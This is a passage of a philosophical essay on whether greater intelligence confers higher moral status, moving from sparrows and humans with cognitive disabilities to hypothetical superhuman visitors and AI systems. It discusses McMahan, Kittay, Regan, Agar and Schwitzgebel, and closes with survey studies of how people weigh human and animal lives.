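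On the encyclopedia's reading, McMahan softens this conclusion by giving relatives special duties. Parents should treat a severely disabled child as an equal, and other people should respect that duty. But a child whose parents die, and who has nobody else close to her, would then lose most of this protection, even though many people would say that an orphan needs more of it.

McMahan comes closer than anyone else in this debate to accepting the sparrow argument. But the students' answers don't quite support step 4, because they name several capacities, some of which, such as free will and a moral sense, aren't kinds of intelligence. A brilliant being that couldn't tell right from wrong would have only some of these capacities. Because McMahan thinks it equally wrong to kill any person, whatever that person's abilities, he also needs an answer to Arneson.

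### Objections from people who live with disability

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the comparison in premise 3. McMahan quotes her reply to the question of whether some humans have an animal's cognition: "I do not know what that means." She points out that some people with severe cognitive disabilities plainly appreciate music. It isn't clear which animal resembles a person who loves Beethoven but can't feed herself.

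McMahan answers that human brains develop gradually. A foetus that has just become conscious has lower capacities than an adult chimpanzee, and a few years later the child has higher ones, so at some point in between, the child's capacities must have been roughly comparable to the chimpanzee's. An injury or genetic condition could stop development at that point or earlier. He accepts that someone who appreciates music may not belong to the group he means, but says we would still have to show that appreciating music affects moral status.

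This makes it likely that such humans exist, but it doesn't establish who they are. Singer's record shows how hard that is to judge. In 1994 he wrote that we can't expect a child with Down syndrome to learn a foreign language or develop an appreciation of science fiction. Bérubé (2008), in *More untimely stuff about disability*, replies that his son Jamie, who has Down syndrome, loves *Star Wars* and can ask for goat's cheese in French. Premise 3 doesn't describe people with Down syndrome, but a philosopher who underestimated Jamie could also underestimate someone who can't speak.

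At a conference that year, Bérubé also argued to McMahan that whenever people have tried to exclude some humans from the class of beings with rights, the results have been terrible, so we should have learned to include every human who is born. McMahan replied that there is still a moral difference between killing someone in the room and killing a squirrel, and that he wanted to know what explains it. Bérubé agreed about the squirrel, but said that a few hundred years earlier the two of them would have found it just as obvious that a slave's life mattered less than a free man's.

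His argument supports a rule of including all humans more than it supports the belief that all humans have equal status. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a similar rule of presuming that every human has full status, because we so easily underestimate people and doing so harms them so much. Another reason for the presumption is that a disabled child often develops abilities she wouldn't have otherwise when people talk and respond to her as someone who can take part. But the entry admits that part of this defence seems grudging, because it implies that with perfect tests we could stop presuming. Bérubé's remark about slaves should also worry anyone who feels sure that a sparrow's life hardly matters.

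Kittay also objects to McMahan's assumption that only facts about an individual's own mind can give that individual moral status. In her view, relationships such as being someone's daughter may matter too. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* (2016) argues that neither philosopher's theory is enough to support their conclusions, because McMahan's has trouble with severely disabled infants and Kittay's with infants who have no family or community to support them. It traces both philosophers' conclusions to deeply held convictions about who must count as a moral equal.

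Someone who agrees with Kittay would object to step 3 of the sparrow argument. In that step, we ignore the effects on other people so that we can see how much the victim matters. If she matters partly because of her place among others, ignoring it removes some of what we wanted to measure. This view helps explain why killing a human seems worse than killing a sparrow, but it is much less helpful in the case of a highly intelligent stranger from another planet who has no connection with anyone.

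### Belonging to a kind, and what might have been

Others try to keep McMahan's view of capacities while still holding that all humans are equal. Thomas Scanlon suggests that we owe justification to any being of a kind that is normally able to respond to reasons, whether or not that particular being can. He also thinks that humans have a reason to treat anyone born to humans as one of them.

McMahan asks how the nature of some individuals could determine how we should treat others who lack that nature. James Rachels raises the opposite problem. If we should treat individuals according to what is normal for their species, a chimpanzee that learned to read and write couldn't go to university, because other chimpanzees can't read. We can adapt his example by supposing that the far more intelligent being is a sparrow born with an astonishing mind. If status depended only on what is normal for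 the species, killing it would be no worse than killing any other sparrow. Almost nobody would accept that, so individual capacities must matter to some extent.

Scanlon needn't deny this, because he treats belonging to such a kind as only one way to have full status. But appealing to birth and kinship raises a further problem, because aliens would have no reason to respect such ties between humans. If they came here, they might owe full respect to most of us but not to people with radical cognitive disabilities.

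Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, offers a different explanation. He calls a being a person if it is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. A man left without these capacities by an injury early in life isn't a person, but unlike a dog, he could have been one. Kagan calls him a "modal person" and suggests he matters more than an animal with a similar mind. Kagan thinks most of us already believe something like this, though he isn't confident that anyone can adequately defend it.

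DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares missing the chance to become a person to missing a field goal in American football. If a kicker narrowly misses a field goal he could have made, his supporters have good reason to regret it, but his team gets no points for coming close. Similarly, we may regret that someone never became a person without thinking that the missed chance gives him a higher moral status.

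DeGrazia then imagines two infants without cerebral hemispheres. One lacks them because something went wrong in the womb, and the other because of genes without which he would never have existed. Only the first could have been a person, so only he gets the higher status, although neither will ever feel or think anything. In his later book, Kagan avoids this result by holding that what a being could have been raises its status only if its actual capacities already give it some.

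That leaves a problem about dogs. DeGrazia supposes that gene therapy could gradually turn a dog into a person. Once the therapy existed, every normal dog could have been a person, including those that never received it, so a laboratory's success would raise the status of them all. McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* gives a similar example and raises a dilemma about infants. If only those who have lost the chance to become persons count as modal persons, an infant missing most of its brain might outrank a healthy newborn. If those who still have the chance also count, a mature foetus might outrank a severely impaired adult, because it is closer to becoming a person.

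Kagan accepts much of the sparrow argument but replaces intelligence at step 4 with the capacity for welfare and agency. Whether a being could have been a person doesn't help explain the moral gap between the two killings, since the more intelligent being already is one. It only helps protect some humans from what the explanation would otherwise imply about them.

### Regan's lifeboat

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argues that every "subject-of-a-life" has equal inherent value. A subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and some sense of its own future, and its life can go well or badly for it. Regan is confident that normal mammals over a year old qualify, and several kinds of birds probably do too. He denies that inherent value comes in degrees, because if it did, gifted people could claim to matter more than others.

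Regan's critics often cite his lifeboat example. Four humans and a dog are in a boat that can hold only four, and all will die unless one goes overboard. Regan says it should be the dog, because the dog would lose fewer opportunities for satisfaction by dying than any of the humans would. He adds that we should sacrifice even a million dogs to save the four humans.

Regan can defend this as consistent with equal value, since two patients may matter equally even though a doctor should treat the one with the worse injury first. The million dogs make no difference because Regan compares what each individual would lose and doesn't add the losses together. On the earlier made-up figures, the more intelligent being loses 500 by dying and a sparrow loses 6. A million sparrows would together lose 6 million, 12,000 times as much as the intelligent being, but each would lose only 6.

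Regan can therefore explain why destroying the more intelligent being seems worse. Both killings violate the same right, but destroying the intelligent being does much more harm. So he accepts step 1 and rejects step 4. His explanation fails when the intelligent being has only a day to live, because it then loses only 0.027, while the sparrow loses 6. If one of them had to leave the lifeboat, Regan would have to choose the intelligent being. The same reasoning could require him to sacrifice a human with very little to look forward to rather than a dog.

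Arneson's question about Rawls also applies to Regan. If memory and a sense of the future come in degrees, why shouldn't the value that depends on them? Regan can reply that a being either has a life that matters to it or doesn't. This seems more promising than saying that a being either has a sense of justice or doesn't, because a life can matter completely to someone who understands little else. Regan's criterion also includes many more humans than Rawls's, though not those who can never be conscious.

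### Nussbaum on likeness to humans

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Justice for Animals* (2023) against defending apes and elephants on the ground that their minds are like ours. This approach ranks animals by how closely they resemble us and leaves out abilities we lack, such as the magnetic sense many birds use to navigate. Nussbaum thinks justice requires that each sentient animal have a real chance to live a life characteristic of its species.

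In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum says that the complexity of a creature's life affects what can harm it but doesn't give it greater worth. Denying a woman an education harms her. A sparrow doesn't need an education, but a cage that stops it from flying harms it. Killing the more intelligent being may therefore be worse because it destroys more, and step 4 fails on her view for much the same reason as it does on Regan's.

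Complexity might seem to be just another way to rank creatures. Nussbaum can answer that a creature's complexity affects only what can harm it, not how much it matters. But someone still has to decide which abilities make a life complex, and humans will more readily notice abilities they have themselves. A bird's song and sense of direction may be more complex than they seem to us.

Nussbaum also has to decide what to do about people who can't live a typical human life. At the conference Bérubé attended, she argued that guardians should vote on behalf of adults whose cognitive disabilities prevent them from voting, so that these adults don't lose an important part of citizenship. Here the norms of the species protect people who wouldn't be protected on the basis of their own capacities. The same norms would do less for Rachels's chimpanzee, which needs a library as well as the forest that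 a typical chimpanzee needs.

### Korsgaard asks "worse for whom?"

Bernard Williams denied that we can rank the world's inhabitants independently of any particular perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, such a ranking would require the universe to have a point of view. We value reason and self-consciousness because we are human, and he thinks we may favour other humans without being prejudiced in the way racists are. But the more intelligent being need not be human. Arneson imagines aliens that look like green slime but are capable of rational, autonomous agency, and thinks we would owe them the same respect as humans. If we agree because we value reason wherever we find it, the argument from species overlap applies to us again, even though the standard is our own.

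In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard holds that whatever is good must be good for someone. Flying is good for the sparrow, and solving equations may be good for the intelligent being. If someone says that the being's life is more important, Korsgaard asks to whom. It is more important to the being and its friends, but the sparrow's life is more important to the sparrow, and she thinks there is no other point of view from which one of them matters more.

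Mill's judges and Singer's chooser, who remembers being a horse, need a standard independent of the lives they compare. Korsgaard thinks no such standard exists, so she would object to step 2 of the sparrow argument unless "much worse" means worse for somebody in particular.

Korsgaard is a Kantian, but unlike Kant, she doesn't leave animals out. When we pursue our own good, we treat it as worth pursuing because it is good for us. Much of that good, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, is good for us as animals. She thinks this commits us to treating other animals as ends in themselves too, so she accepts step 1.

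Korsgaard's view seems to make some easy choices difficult. If we can either save a sparrow's life or spare the intelligent being a scratch, we should surely save the sparrow. Korsgaard can say that death is a disaster by the sparrow's own standard and that a scratch is trivial by the being's. But if we compare harms this way, each of them loses everything when it dies, so we have no reason to save the being first. She may accept that. Anyone who can't believe it has to explain how to compare two lives without using a standard that belongs to only one of them.

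Korsgaard can still explain why killing the intelligent being seems worse to us. We have plans, so we easily imagine what that being loses, while we can hardly imagine the sparrow's loss. As a Kantian, she could also say that the being can suffer wrongs that a sparrow can't. It can understand what its killer proposes and refuse, in which case the killer overrides its decision as well as ending its life. A view that doesn't rank minds can accept this difference, but the difference doesn't help us decide which of the two to rescue from a fire when we have time to save only one and neither has refused anything.

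## Whether a being far more intelligent than humans would count for more than a human

The view that more intelligent beings matter more has not disadvantaged most humans so far, because the less intelligent victim has usually been a sparrow, a pig or a cow. Nozick asks how visitors might treat us if they ranked above us as people usually think we rank above animals. Suppose one such visitor is as far above an ordinary woman in intelligence as she is above a sparrow. A fire threatens them both, and we can save only one. If the woman matters more than a sparrow because she is more intelligent, it seems we should save the visitor.

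### The argument turned on humans

Someone who accepts the sparrow argument seems committed to the following.

1. A human matters much more than a sparrow, even when both would lose equally much by dying.
2. The human matters more because she is far more intelligent.
3. The visitor is as far above the human in intelligence as she is above the sparrow.
4. If a gap in intelligence makes one being matter much more than another, an equal gap higher up does the same.
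5. So the visitor matters much more than a human, even when both would lose equally much by dying.

Anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to reject a premise, and each rejection has a cost.

| Premise rejected | What one says instead | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sparrows and humans have equal status, and only their losses differ | A woman with one day left no longer comes before a healthy sparrow |
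| 2 | Something else raises humans above sparrows, such as the ability to choose one's own ends | Intelligence as such no longer explains the difference |
| 3 | No mind could be that far above ours | One has to explain why humans are so near the top |
| 4 | Status stops rising, or nearly stops, at about the human level | One has to explain why it stops there |

David Friedman's complaint that intelligence has no proper unit could be raised against premise 3, since without a unit "as far above" has no exact meaning. But the argument works without a unit if the visitor understands things that no human could ever follow, just as the woman understands train timetables and no sparrow ever will.

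Bernard Williams would let us save the woman because she is one of us. That may justify our choice, but it doesn't make her matter more than the visitor. A second visitor could save its friend for the same reason.

One could also replace intelligence in premise 2 with a quality that the visitor might have less of. Gray (2020) understands moral status as vulnerability and, according to *Weak transhumanism*, argues that radically enhancing a being could lower its status. A visitor that almost nothing could hurt might then matter less than a sparrow. But vulnerability seems to affect how much protection a being needs, not how much it matters. A frail man needs more protection than his healthy sister, but they matter equally.

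### More of what already counts

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which a being might matter more than a human. The most straightforward is to have much more of something that already makes humans matter. For a utilitarian, such a being might be a machine capable of vastly more happiness than any person. For someone who ranks beings by their rationality, it might be one that reasons far better than we do about what we owe each other. For someone who values flourishing, it might be one with richer friendships, better work and more imaginative play.

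The obstacle is that we treat people as equals although they differ in all these respects. A moody woman who feels great joy and great misery doesn't deserve more consideration than her placid brother. If people have full status because each has enough of some quality, then a visitor with far more of it also has enough, and is our equal. Schwitzgebel sees two ways the visitor could still count for more. It might have so much more of the quality that it differs from us in kind. Or it might have equal status in principle but deserve more weight in practice, because it has more at stake.

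Allen Buchanan (2009), in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, presents a similar obstacle in a debate about whether genetic or cybernetic technology could raise people's moral status. He is sympathetic to the view that persons have their status because they can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. On that view, anyone who can do these things at all has that status, however well they do them. Making someone better at them would improve that person without making them a higher kind of being.

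Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks there could be "post-persons", whose moral status is higher than that of persons. He points out that almost everyone would accept that a sheep engineered to have the mental powers of a human would gain the moral protections that persons have. To show that status could rise beyond that of persons, he borrows Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement affects status, while above a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't affect it but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class but moves the best ones up to the advanced class.

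All the people we know to be equals fall within the ordinary human range, so a weak threshold explains their equality just as well as a strong one. Human equality is therefore compatible with a higher status for visitors, but that gives us no reason to believe they have one. The school has a reason for its advanced class, since fluent students would learn nothing in the intermediate one. We would similarly need to know what a visitor can do that calls for a different kind of treatment. If authority over one's own life is what sets persons apart, the woman already has it in full, and the visitor can't have more.

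*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* makes a stronger claim against views like Buchanan's, arguing that people who base moral status on respect for persons are committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons. This follows if they respect persons for how well they reason, but it is harder to see why it would follow if they respect persons for being able to reason and answer for themselves at all.

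### A quality nobody can conceive

Schwitzgebel's second route to superhuman moral standing is through a quality that humans lack and can't imagine. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and some features of the world may be equally far beyond us. Perhaps turtles matter somewhat because they feel pleasure and pain, and humans matter more because they can also consider and follow ethical norms. A far more intelligent being might have a further quality, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, that makes it matter more still. People who think only one quality counts can reject this argument, but those who think several count have no clear reason to believe that humans have all of them.

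Buchanan finds the idea of a higher moral status unconvincing when nobody can say what a being would need to have it. But in a passage Agar quotes, he also warns us not to "confuse a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence". Agar replies that we should expect to be unable to say. Someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof, even if slowly. Similarly, if we understood the reasoning that gave post-persons their higher status, we could do some of it ourselves, and so would be post-persons too, though less capable ones.

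This explains our ignorance, but it would equally explain our ignorance of something that doesn't exist. So Agar adds an argument from experience. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. The ability to reason about what to do seems to have no upper limit, unlike knowledge of English, which could in principle be complete. Since this ability could improve so far beyond ours, he thinks there is probably a moral status higher than that of persons. He compares this to inferring from intelligent life on our planet that there is probably intelligent life on others, and thinks his argument is stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

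The three cases are weaker evidence than they seem. They give us only two rises in status to extrapolate from, the first of which starts at zero, with the rock. Each rise also comes with a new ability. Sheep can feel, which rocks can't, and persons can also reason about right and wrong. This pattern might lead us to expect a higher status for a being with a new ability, but not for one that is only much better at reasoning. And if the new ability were not a kind of intelligence, the visitor's higher status would not support the sparrow argument.

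Agar also thinks we should defer to much cleverer beings about whether they matter more than we do, provided they are sincere. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. But the mathematicians have nothing to gain from that equation, while the cleverer beings would gain a great deal if we accepted that they matter more. Plenty of sincere people have overrated their own kind. The beings' opinion would be much better evidence if they concluded that we matter as much as they do.

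### Beings that nobody can count

The third route depends on how we count persons and doesn't require the visitor to have more of anything. Equality means counting each person once, which works only if we can say how many persons there are. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that splits into a hundred copies at will and later merges some or all of them. Future AI systems might be able to do this. He suggests that we might treat the monster as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others, which would be a partly superhuman standing. In *Strange Intelligence* (2026), he adds that theories of individual rights also need stable, countable persons.

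Suppose the monster splits into a hundred copies on Monday, planning to merge again on Wednesday. On Tuesday the copies are in a burning building with two ordinary people, and we can save only one group. We should save the hundred if we count bodies, but the two if we count the lives that will still be separate on Thursday. What the copies have done since Monday might also matter, because copies that have made different friends and plans lose more by dying than copies that have only waited to merge.

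Schwitzgebel also imagines a huge being with overlapping parts. It thinks and does about as much as several humans but doesn't divide neatly into individuals. We could treat it roughly as a group, or as a single being whose interests count for more than those of one person.

This problem has little to do with intelligence. A sparrow that could split into a hundred sparrows and merge again would raise it too.

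### What a higher status would permit

Many people think that persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one to benefit others. If so, it is hard to see what further protection a higher status could give. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, takes the possibility of higher status seriously, and Agar reports his answer that inviolability comes in degrees. It may be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. So we may sacrifice an innocent person to save some number of lives, but it might be wrong to sacrifice a being of higher status to save the same number. For example, even if we may kill one human to save ten thousand others, we might still have to spare the visitor.

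The visitor might also have more freedom to use us. McMahan observes that most people think it permissible, and perhaps even required, to kill an adult chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human. If the visitor outranked the woman in the same way, its surgeons could permissibly kill her for her organs to save it, even if it had no more to lose than she did.

Agar thinks such emergencies might be rare. He worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone brings a large benefit instead of preventing a disaster. Scientists do painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for people, and nobody would put a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for the treatment. Post-persons descended from humans might find us equally useful for studying their diseases.

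Whether the visitors could justify sacrificing us for such benefits depends on why we may not do the same to one another. Agar considers two explanations. The first is that nobody may sacrifice persons because persons can reason about what to do. If so, the visitors' arrival changes nothing, since we can still reason. The second is that nobody may sacrifice persons because nobody has a higher status than they do, in which case we lose our protection when the visitors arrive. Agar prefers the second explanation because we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to help people, and in both cases a being of lower status serves one of higher status. But the first explanation fits these cases just as well, since carrots and monkeys can't reason as persons do. To tell the two apart, we would need a being that can reason as we do but that others may still use as they use monkeys, and we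 know of none.

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes a milder loss, which is exclusion from politics. Adults keep children out of elections and run institutions that some people with cognitive disabilities can't understand. Superior beings might similarly be entitled to set up a political system too complicated for us to take part in. But they could exclude us for lack of ability while accepting that we matter as much as they do, just as a child matters as much as her parents and still can't vote.

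Higher status wouldn't make it permissible to kill us for no reason. The sparrow matters less than the woman, but killing it for no reason is still wrong. Nozick gives an example of killing for a small benefit. He imagines that he enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in front of the only place where he can do it, and swinging the bat would smash its head. He wants only the exercise and gets no fun from hurting the cow. If that isn't a good enough reason to kill a cow, it wouldn't be a good enough reason for a visitor to kill the woman. The visitor might, however, point out that people kill animals because they like the taste of meat, a pleasure that McMahan considers trivial compared with what the animals go through.

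Higher status also doesn't settle whether we may fight back. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's essay argues that people kill wolves and disease-carrying mosquitoes that threaten them, and that we could do the same to aliens or AI systems, however intelligent. That may be right, but it has no bearing on who matters more. A man who attacks you with an axe has the same moral status as you, and you may still kill him if there is no other way to stop him. So an alien or AI system could have a higher moral status than us and still have no right to attack us.

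It is less clear what the woman may do if the surgeons are justified in taking her organs. Even if it is right to sacrifice the power plant workers for the town, many people would probably think the workers do nothing wrong by trying to escape. The woman might likewise be free to resist the surgeons.

### Whether anyone should create such beings

Agar thinks post-persons are possible and that we ought not to risk creating them. He assumes that they would treat us exactly as we deserve rather than enslave us, but thinks this would still be bad for us, because their needs would rightly come before ours. He compares creating them to releasing greenhouse gases. Even if people later shared out the remaining land perfectly fairly, those left without any could complain about the earlier choices that made land scarce. Since we have no duty to create post-persons, we can avoid having to meet their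 needs by not creating them.

Agar also doubts that post-persons would compensate us for the harms they caused, because people do so little for the animals they use. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects that this evidence comes from a world in which people often mistreat animals, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. He thinks we should instead ask how animals would fare if people treated them only in justified ways. If morality requires generous compensation for those one harms, the animals might be no worse off than if humans had never existed, and we might likewise be no worse off with post-persons than without them.

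Douglas adds that creating post-persons could be right even if it did make us worse off. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that has all the present animals but no persons. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It is not at all clear that adding the persons would be wrong, and post-persons might have even better lives. If existing people became post-persons and remained the same individuals, the change would also benefit them, because sacrificing them would be harder to justify.

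The example is persuasive partly because we are the ones the observer would be creating. A chimpanzee that could follow the argument might disagree. Agar can also say that nobody is worse off for never having existed, so the observer would wrong no one by leaving the world alone, whereas the animals could complain if he added humans. That reply is plausible, but if only existing beings can complain and their complaints decide the matter, we must accept the awkward conclusion that it would have been better not to add humans, however well their lives went.

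### Enormous welfare without higher status

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss beings with so much welfare that they would outweigh humans without having a higher moral status. DeGrazia's view allows for this. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, explains that on what DeGrazia calls the Interests Model, all sentient beings have the same status, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. That is why we should normally save a human before a dog, and we could have the same reason to save the visitor before the human.

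As with the intelligent being and the sparrow, we can separate moral status from the size of the loss by shortening the visitor's life. If the visitor has only a minute left, and that minute is worth less than the woman's fifty years, anyone who would still save the visitor must think it has a higher status than she does.

The difference between having more welfare and having a higher moral status also affects what others may do to us. A side constraint against killing a woman for her organs still protects her when the organs would go to a visitor with enormous welfare. But if the visitor had a higher moral status than she does, she might lose that protection altogether, as a chimpanzee seems to when its organs could save a human.

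Greater welfare can exist without greater intelligence, and it can be spread across many beings. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) combine two claims that many people might accept separately. One is that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. The other is that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so if they all had that much, they would together count for 10<sup>13</sup> humans, over a thousand times the number alive today. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether we should accept this result or reject a principle that leads to it. Anyone who thinks the visitor's welfare outweighs ours has to consider whether the insects' welfare does too.

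### One visitor against one human, then against a thousand

In the fire example, we first assume that the visitor and each human would lose equally much by dying. We multiply each loss by the victim's status and add up the results. The made-up scores we used earlier were 5 for a sparrow and 100 for an ordinary adult, or 20 times the sparrow's score. A visitor with 20 times the adult's score would have 2,000. For diminishing returns, the table uses the square root of the score divided by 100.

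| How status depends on the score | Sparrow | Human | Visitor | Visitor or one human? | Visitor or 1,000 humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | Visitor | Humans, by 1,000 to 20 |
| Diminishing returns | 0.22 | 1 | 4.5 | Visitor | Humans, by 1,000 to 4.5 |
| Threshold at 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Equal | Humans, by 1,000 to 1 |

The thousand humans together count for more than the visitor on every scale. To outweigh them, the visitor would need a score above 100,000 on the linear scale or above 100 million on the scale with diminishing returns. No score would be enough on the scale with a threshold.

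But the linear scale also makes one human count for only 20 sparrows, and diminishing returns reduce that to 4.5. Someone who would save the woman rather than a thousand sparrows, even if each sparrow had as much to lose as she did, needs a steeper scale. If we raise the ratio of the scores to the power of 2.31, she counts for about 1,012 sparrows (20<sup>2.31</sup>). On that scale, the visitor also counts for about 1,012 humans, so we should save it and leave a thousand people in the fire.

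Any scale on which equal ratios of intelligence have equal effects gives the visitor the same advantage over us that we have over sparrows. We can keep our advantage and deny the visitor's only if the scale flattens out above us, which is what made Huemer suspicious of Caplan's curve. A threshold flattens out in the same way, so it is open to the same suspicion unless there is a good reason to put it where it is, such as that all beings above it can make decisions about their own lives.

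Even if a threshold is justified, the visitor's death could still outweigh a thousand human deaths if the visitor has far more to lose. The woman, like the intelligent being in the earlier figures, would lose 500 units of welfare by dying, so a thousand people like her would lose 500,000. A visitor with a thousand years left, each worth 1,000 units, would lose a million. Its status is no higher than theirs, but if we decide by adding up the losses, we should save the visitor over the thousand people.

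If we refuse to add the losses together, the humans fare worse. No single human loses as much as the visitor, so the rule by which Regan would sacrifice a million dogs implies that we should let a million humans die to save the visitor. The thousand people would be safe if we counted each individual equally, however much each had to lose. But we would then also have to toss a coin to decide whether to save a woman with fifty years left to live or a man with one day.

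## What people judge in such cases, and what those judgements are worth

The argument about the sparrow depends on most people agreeing that destroying the more intelligent being is much worse. Psychologists have put similar cases to thousands of people, though usually with monkeys, chimpanzees, dogs or pigs in place of the sparrow. Their results show how many people agree and give some clues about why.

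### How people rate other minds

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, an adult man, a frog, a dog, a robot and God. One survey asked which character in each pair was more likely to be able to feel pain. Others asked, for example, about memory or which character the respondent liked more. 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

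The answers about mental capacities formed two groups, which Gray and her colleagues called Experience and Agency. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. Agency includes self-control, planning, memory and thought, so it covers much of what we mean by intelligence. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and Agency for 8 per cent. Of the characters on the list, God was the most like a Vulcan, because people thought God had a lot of Agency but little Experience.

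When Gray and colleagues asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated strongly with Experience (0.85) and only weakly with Agency (0.26). But the wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both. This fits McMahan's observation that people think an animal's lower status matters more to killing it than to hurting it. The evidence is only rough, because the question about harm measured how upset people would be, not how wrong they thought the harm was. The adult humans also came near the top on both scales, so people may have wanted to save them just because they were human.

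Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, argue from a series of experiments that people treat Experience and Agency as independent signs that a being matters. They think this explains why some philosophers base moral standing on feeling and others on complex thought. If they are right, we should be careful about citing ordinary opinion in support of either tradition. For example, if a Kantian finds that most people respect reason, that common attitude may be the source of Kant's conviction and so not independent evidence for it.

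### Clever chimpanzees

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, separated intelligence from species by inventing cases in which the animal is at least as intelligent as the human. They told 250 Americans about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans who had either a lower or a higher level of mental capacity. The two levels were the same for both species, and all the individuals could suffer equally. Two of them had a fatal disease, and there was only enough medicine for one. When both were at the higher level, 78 per cent of participants favoured the human. When the human was at the lower level and the chimpanzee at the higher, 66 per cent still favoured the human and only 13.6 per cent favoured the chimpanzee.

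Another 253 Americans considered humans and chimpanzees with capacities at the level of an animal, at the level of an ordinary human, or beyond those of any ordinary human. The table shows whom they favoured, averaged across each type of pair.

| Choice | Favoured the first | Thought either choice equally right | Favoured the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or less capable chimpanzee | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
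| Human or equally capable chimpanzee | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Human or more capable chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| More or less capable human | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% |
| More or less capable chimpanzee | 61.7% | 37.1% | 1.2% |

Greater intelligence led many people to favour the chimpanzee, but species mattered more. The last row is the closest to the sparrow comparison because neither victim is human. Most people there favoured the more intelligent one, but over a third didn't, and people were almost evenly divided about the two humans.

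These answers don't show that people value intelligence in itself. In the first experiment, the individuals at the higher level also had language, closer relationships, plans, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as grief and guilt. A chimpanzee with all of these probably has more to lose by dying, so someone who saves it may be preventing the greater loss.

Caviola and colleagues also tested the idea that an individual's moral status depends on what is normal for its kind. They divided 559 people into three groups. One group chose whether to save humans or monkeys, and the other two chose whether to save humans or imaginary aliens called Atlans. One Atlan group read that Atlans normally have advanced minds, and the other that they normally have basic ones, with a few exceptions in each case. This made no significant difference to whom people chose to save. The result suggests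 that most people don't base such choices on the normal capacities of a species, though it doesn't refute philosophers who think those capacities matter.

People also protect humans who have no intelligence at all. Caviola et al. (2020) studied when people think it right to harm animals or humans for a greater good. Participants were more willing to harm animals than humans, even humans with no mental capacities, such as patients in a persistent vegetative state. Nozick called a similar view "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", but his reason for protecting people was that they can plan their lives, which these patients can't.

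### What children say

Adults may favour humans partly because they have learned to. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 people, a mix of adults and children aged five to nine, whether they would save humans or various numbers of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over even 100 animals. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most children would save ten pigs over one human.

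The children might have cared less about species or less about intelligence. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested both possibilities with 122 people in the United States and 185 in Spain, again both adults and children. In their story, a magical snowfall had made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less so. The smart ones could speak, solve hard puzzles and plan, while the others couldn't, but all could feel pain and emotion equally. Two boats were sinking, and participants could save only one.

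A score of −1 in the table means that everyone saved the first victim, and a score of 1 means that everyone saved the second.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| Smart person or less smart person | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
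| Smart monkey or less smart monkey | −0.52 | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.34 |

The adults clearly preferred the smart monkey to the less smart one. The Spanish children also significantly preferred the smarter victim of the same species, but the American children did not. The children cared less than the adults about whether a victim was human. When a monkey was smarter than any human, the adults still leaned slightly towards saving the person, while the children leaned towards the monkey. So the adults didn't consistently apply the principle that would put a far more intelligent visitor ahead of us.

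The Spanish participants also had to choose between one victim and five. The adults tended to save five less smart monkeys over one smart monkey (0.48), and five less smart people over one smart person (0.53). Anyone who made these choices and thinks the value of lives adds up must give the smart victim less than five times the weight of a less smart one, far from Caplan's million cows. When an equally smart person replaced the smart monkey against the five less smart monkeys, the adults slightly favoured saving the one (−0.15).

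Even that preference for the person is surprisingly weak compared with the one in the earlier study, in which almost all adults put one human ahead of 100 dogs. The studies used different animals, stories and participants, any of which might explain the difference. But if the answers vary this much, it is risky to infer from them how much worse one killing is than another.

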